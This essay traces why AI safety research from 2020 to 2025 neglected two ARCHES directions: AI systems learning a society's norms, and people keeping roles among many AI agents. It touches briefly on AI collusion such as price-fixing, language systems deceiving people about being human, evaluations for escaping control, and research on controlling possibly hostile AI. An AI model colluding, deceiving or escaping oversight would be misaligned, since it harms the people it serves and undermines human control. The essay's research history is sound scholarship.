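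The Center on Long-Term Risk was already working on similar problems. It wants to prevent futures with suffering on an enormous scale, and it considers conflict between powerful AI systems one way they could come about. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, a working paper for the center, ask how rivals should design the learning agents that will act for them. Their answer, "learning tit-for-tat", has four parts:

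1. The designers choose a measure of everyone's total welfare.
2. Each agent learns to act in the way that maximizes it.
3. Since an agent can't see the other's full strategy, it estimates from behaviour whether the other is still following the plan.
4. If the other seems to have abandoned the plan, the agent punishes it.

In two simulated dilemmas, agents using learning tit-for-tat cooperated with each other and avoided exploitation by selfish agents. The approach has much in common with program equilibrium, since the owners again choose whole agents. But Direction 29 needs a human among the players, and Clifton and Riché include people only as owners, without considering whether a person could play alongside the agents. Direction 27 also differs, because its AI systems would learn terms that a society already lives by, including duties to outsiders. Learning tit-for-tat agents follow a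 measure of welfare that their designers gave them, and it covers only the players.

In February 2025, a month after the gradual-disempowerment paper appeared online, the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025). The report divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that make them more likely. Two factors are close to the ARCHES directions. "Selection pressures" are part of the displacement scenario, in which competition favours firms that automate. Programs that read each other's code can help solve "commitment problems".

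Displacement doesn't fit easily under any of the three failures, though. Suppose two companies replace their buyers and sales staff with AI agents that never misunderstand each other, fight or fix prices. Someone studying cooperation between machines could call this a success, even though everyone who used to do the work has lost their role. Cooperation between AI and people, which the 2020 agenda also covers, comes closer to Direction 29, but a company can still save money by replacing a person who works well with a machine.

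So there was little work on the place people would have among many AI systems, even though there was no shortage of work on such systems in general.

### Seven explanations

The possible reasons for this shortage are supported by different kinds of evidence, and each implies a prediction that can be partly checked against the record.

| Explanation | Kind of evidence | What it would predict |
|---|---|---|
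| Researchers thought alignment more useful | Statements from 2020 and 2021 | Work on many systems comes mainly from people with other priorities |
| The problems looked like governance | Statements from 2020 | Governance researchers take them up |
| The directions lacked definitions and benchmarks | Mostly inference | The better-defined direction attracts more work |
| Language models made one assistant with one user the standard case | Inference from publication counts | The gap widens after 2021 and narrows once models act as agents |
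| Companies and funders had little reason to pay | Analysis by outsiders in 2024 | Universities and nonprofits do more than companies |
| Better cooperation among machines might exclude people | The danger: statements from 2020. The motive: inference | Researchers avoid projects that involve only machines |
| ARCHES had few readers and its authors moved on | Partly statements from 2020 | Interest returns when somebody champions the subject |

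### Many researchers preferred to work on alignment

The best evidence from the time is in the comments under *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). Paul Christiano asked what technical research could add once a single AI system reliably did what a single user wanted. In his view, a company or government could use the same methods to make AI serve it, and AI systems representing different people could then deal with one another in markets and democracies, much as people do now. He agreed that important problems would remain, but asked which of them technical work could address.

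Vanessa Kosoy wasn't convinced that "social" alignment, between all AI systems and society, should come before "atomic" alignment, between one system and one user. The future may contain almost nothing that anyone values if atomic alignment fails, while a failure of social alignment alone could let a minority use loyal AI to gain absolute power. Which to work on first depends on how hard each problem is, how much of it others will solve anyway, and how bad life would be for everyone outside the minority.

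Rohin Shah thought research closely related to preference learning would serve even Critch's own goals. Public demands on AI, such as fairness, are usually vague, so engineers must turn them into a signal they can train a system on, then make sure the system still behaves well in unfamiliar situations. Alignment researchers were already studying both steps. Shah expected that within ten years this work could, for example, stop language systems from deceiving people into thinking they were human. He likewise favored alignment over coordination in his 2021 review of the production web.

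Critch replied to Christiano that giving everyone a more powerful and loyal AI system could make society less stable, because people might fight over what the systems were doing and whether they were fair. He wanted systems that served their users but also fit into society, with a structure that let others see that they were fair and beneficial. This is very close to the aim of Direction 27, but he didn't mention the direction or offer a method.

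These comments show that several influential researchers had read the argument and had reasons for doing something else, though not that the whole field agreed. One commenter, Sammy Martin, asked why anyone would put all their hopes on alignment when the alternative was so neglected, and Christiano answered that he wasn't recommending that. A moderator featured the post on the forum.

Critch's own research centre, CHAI, went further. Its *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) called unanalysed interactions among independent AI systems a major, understudied kind of risk, credited ARCHES with highlighting it, and promised to make it a significant part of the centre's research. CHAI had about 25 doctoral students at the time, so this was a real opportunity. But the work it planned on this risk was again about cooperation between machines. Critch planned to make his theorems practical by having agents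 advertise properties that others could check mathematically, and Michael Dennis planned to design agents that tend to cooperate because of how they form beliefs about one another. Two years later, Critch, Dennis and Russell published their paper on programs that look for proof of cooperation. ARCHES had therefore persuaded the centre to study many systems, but apparently not Directions 27 and 29.

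This explanation also fits who did the work. Much of the research on many AI systems came from people with different priorities, such as those at the Center on Long-Term Risk, or from DeepMind's game theorists, whose team didn't describe its work in terms of safety. But it can't explain why so few economists or game theorists outside the alignment community tried Direction 29, since they had no alignment research to give up.

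### The problems looked like politics

Christiano's comments also support a different explanation, that someone who shared his views could take displacement very seriously and still see no reason to write a technical paper about it. He considered improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do for the world, but thought the work would mostly not look like AI research and that computer scientists were probably not the best people to do it.

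Critch argued that technical work would help the public win its demands on companies. Daniel Filan, then also a researcher at CHAI, doubted that winning such demands would always be good. Large companies often shape regulation to keep out smaller rivals, and voters sometimes regulate things they know little about. He wanted researchers to help only with legitimate demands. That makes the job harder for computer scientists, who would have to judge whether a demand is legitimate before starting the technical work.

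Governance researchers had money to work on displacement, if it was a governance problem. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history based on 323 documented events, reports that grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, new institutions concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States both set up safety institutes in 2023, and outside groups began testing models before release. These tests check for abilities such as helping with weapons or escaping control, so a model could pass all of them and still take over a large share of office work.

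Technical researchers may therefore have left displacement to governance researchers, who were busy with more sudden dangers. This is an inference from what both groups chose to study, and nobody appears to have said so at the time. It would also explain why so much was still unsaid by the time of the 2025 paper, which had to bring together economics, culture and the state.

### Better definitions might not have helped much

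These directions may have drawn little technical work because they were vague. ARCHES gave no way to measure success on Direction 27 and only an informal definition for Direction 29, so a doctoral student looking for a thesis topic could reasonably have chosen a problem with a data set and a score to beat. Christiano's request for a clearer account of the technical problems is some evidence from the time for this explanation, which is otherwise an inference.

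Its prediction fails because the better-defined direction seems to have drawn less work. Direction 29 had a named tool, a theorem to start from and a suggested next step, but nobody seems to have taken that step. At least a few researchers did work on the other direction, inferring social norms. One of their experiments, *Social Contract AI*, needed little more than a simple bargaining game and copies of a language model, so the lack of an official benchmark was not a major obstacle by 2023.

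Direction 27 also had a ready test bed in self-driving cars. Before ARCHES, Dorsa Sadigh, a former student connected with CHAI, co-wrote a 2018 paper on reducing congestion when human drivers and automated cars share a road. The *Progress Report* calls this an early example of many people interacting with many AI systems, a problem that would soon be everywhere. Researchers starting on Direction 27 could have built on the paper.

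Interpretability research grew quickly even though its terms were vague. Critch noted that researchers in 2020 didn't agree on the difference between interpretability, transparency and explainability. By the count in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, papers on understanding the inner workings of models still rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Vague terms are much less of a problem when researchers have something to experiment on, and from 2020 interpretability researchers had language models.

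### Language models gave researchers something else to study

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 two weeks before the circulated version of ARCHES. The field soon turned from theories about ideal agents to experiments on large neural networks. Training on human feedback became the main way to make these networks useful. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Most of these papers are not safety research in the narrow sense, because the method became a standard part of building a model.

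This method suits a conversation between one user and one assistant. Raters judge whether an answer is good for the person who asked, but they cannot see how a million such answers together change the way an industry works. Researchers who studied the leading models therefore tended to study single/single delegation, whether or not they thought it was the most important case.

In 2020, Critch predicted that preference learning was about to take off and would create a need for what he called "AI civility", which alignment researchers would dismiss as too soon to think about. He remembered AI researchers dismissing alignment the same way after 2011, when he first became convinced that deep learning would succeed. His forecast that preference learning would not be neglected at all by 2030 came true several years early.

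No researcher appears to have said that language models were the reason for leaving Direction 27 or 29 alone, so the causal claim is an inference. Only 25 papers on human feedback appeared in 2021, so the boom can't explain why so little happened in the first year or two after ARCHES. It better explains where new researchers went from 2022 onward. Another reason to doubt the claim is that language models made some of the neglected research easier, since an experimenter could now simulate a whole community by giving each copy of a model its own instructions.

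### Who would have paid for it?

Delaney and colleagues asked why an AI company would or wouldn't invest in each kind of safety research. When several companies' systems cause harm together, each company can blame the others. Preventing such harm therefore does less for a company's reputation, and governments find it harder to write a rule against it. Companies might also have to test their systems together, which could expose trade secrets or raise antitrust concerns.

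Companies do have a commercial reason to fund research on cooperation between machines, because customers will want agents that can deal safely with other agents. It is much harder to see who would pay for Direction 29, since a company that sells automation would be studying which jobs people don't want automated. It might do so to calm the public, but the research would hardly help its sales. Direction 27 is somewhere in between. A company might pay for a polite AI sales agent, but would be less willing to pay for one that turned down profitable deals.

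Funders outside the companies had some interest in these directions. According to the 2024 shallow review, the Center on Long-Term Risk had publicly announced funding of about $1.3 million for 2023 and 2024. By comparison, the theory group at Christiano's well-known Alignment Research Center had $1.7 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation also helped fund a university laboratory that studies game theory for AI. The laboratory summarized its own weaknesses by saying that its plan was "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

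Grants are a poor guide to what researchers work on. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records only about $1 million in itemized grants for interpretability, far less than its popularity would suggest. Companies were paying for much of that work themselves. Critch had predicted this in 2020, reasoning that developers would need to understand their models to improve them. Company incentives therefore seem to matter more than philanthropy, and they were weakest for the direction that nobody took up.

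This explanation rests on outsiders' analysis, since no company has said publicly that it avoided these topics for lack of profit. Its prediction mostly holds, because universities and nonprofits did nearly all the work on social norms and on programs that read each other's code, with DeepMind as the main exception.

### Did anyone stay away because the work was dangerous?

Critch and Krueger warned in ARCHES that better cooperation among machines might exclude people, and Critch repeated the warning in his 2020 survey. This could have led careful researchers to choose another subject.

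The danger may be real, but it is a poor explanation for the neglect, because there is hardly any sign that it deterred anyone. If fear had shaped the field, researchers would have avoided experiments with machines alone and preferred those with a human player. Instead, cooperation between machines grew into a field with its own foundation, while almost no one studied equilibria that include a person. Critch himself published on cooperation between programs in 2022.

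### A long report with few champions

Most people who heard of ARCHES probably read only a summary. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest that Shah had started, had over 1,700 email subscribers in 2020. Its item on ARCHES covered the introduction and the report's classification of problems, but left out the research directions because they would have made the item too long. A subscriber could therefore learn about multi/multi delegation without learning that anyone had proposed research on it.

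Later work also seems to have used ARCHES as an overview of the field rather than as a list of research to carry out. Delaney and colleagues, for example, used it as one of seven main sources for their categories of safety research, and cited it again when discussing how to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

Length can't fully explain this, because Critch had already had a similar disappointment with a short paper, which he discussed in late 2020 with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety. The paper, published in 2018 with Nishant Desai and Russell, is about two people who share an AI system but disagree about the facts. Critch and his co-authors proved that if the two want a policy that can't be made better in one person's view without making it worse in the other's, the system must gradually give more weight to whichever person predicts better. If Alice thought rain was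 80% likely and Bob thought 40%, a rainy day would change equal weights to two to one in Alice's favour.

The paper had an exact definition and a proof, and it appeared at a leading conference, but Critch said it drew only isolated interest and no burst of further work. He thought people found it hard to keep going when their colleagues weren't "adequately obsessed with it". He had just finished what he called a giant document, presumably ARCHES, and hoped to gather a group to work on the next problems.

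That group doesn't seem to have formed around either direction. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) lists Encultured, the video-game company where Critch tried his next approach, as its entry for coordination failures among many powerful actors, and says the company had about three people. By 2024 the shallow review named Critch under a project on the boundaries between agents and their environment, where five people together did the equivalent of half a full-time job. Krueger had by then co-written a paper on safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use.

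A lack of money and organization best explains why these directions drew less technical work than cooperative AI. The two agendas appeared in the same year and faced the same boom in language models, but cooperative AI acquired a foundation, a board and a university laboratory, so a student who took it up would have had colleagues. Still, the money and organization may have followed interest rather than created it, and cooperation between machines was probably easier to study from the start.

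### What had changed by 2025?

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to matter more to companies as those companies built systems that could act on their own. Assistants that only answer questions rarely interact with other AI systems, but agents that book travel, negotiate prices or edit shared code do so all the time. Such agents came into wide use by 2025, so researchers no longer had to imagine a situation with many users and many systems.

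The field had also grown, which left more room for minority interests. The three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, compared with 48 in 2022. New organizations formed around narrow subjects, including Softmax, which works on alignment among many agents. A topic can also grow quickly. Delaney and colleagues' sample included no papers on controlling AI systems that might be hostile, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 22 outputs on the subject.

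The same review has a group called "Multi-agent first", with six agendas and 62 outputs, or about 8% of the roughly 800 links it collects. These figures are approximate, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and one reader found that several titles in a different section didn't exist. Eight of the outputs come under "Aligning to the social contract", which means deriving rules for AI from an idealized public debate, though the name sounds like Direction 27. Another eight come under aligning AI with the roles it plays in real human practices and institutions, which is closer to what Critch and Krueger had in mind. A further 13 aim to align whole institutions, economies or cultures. None of the six agendas is about finding roles that people would keep.

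Other conditions had changed less. It was still hard to assign blame when several companies' systems caused harm together. Governments had become major funders, but they were turning toward security. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart also dropped "Safety" from its name.

The spread of agents also helps the two directions unequally. A company whose agent offends other people's customers or breaks an unwritten rule of the trade will lose business, so it now has some reason to pay for research like Direction 27. The same agents make Direction 29 more urgent by taking over work that people used to do, but they don't give anyone a commercial reason to fund research on it.
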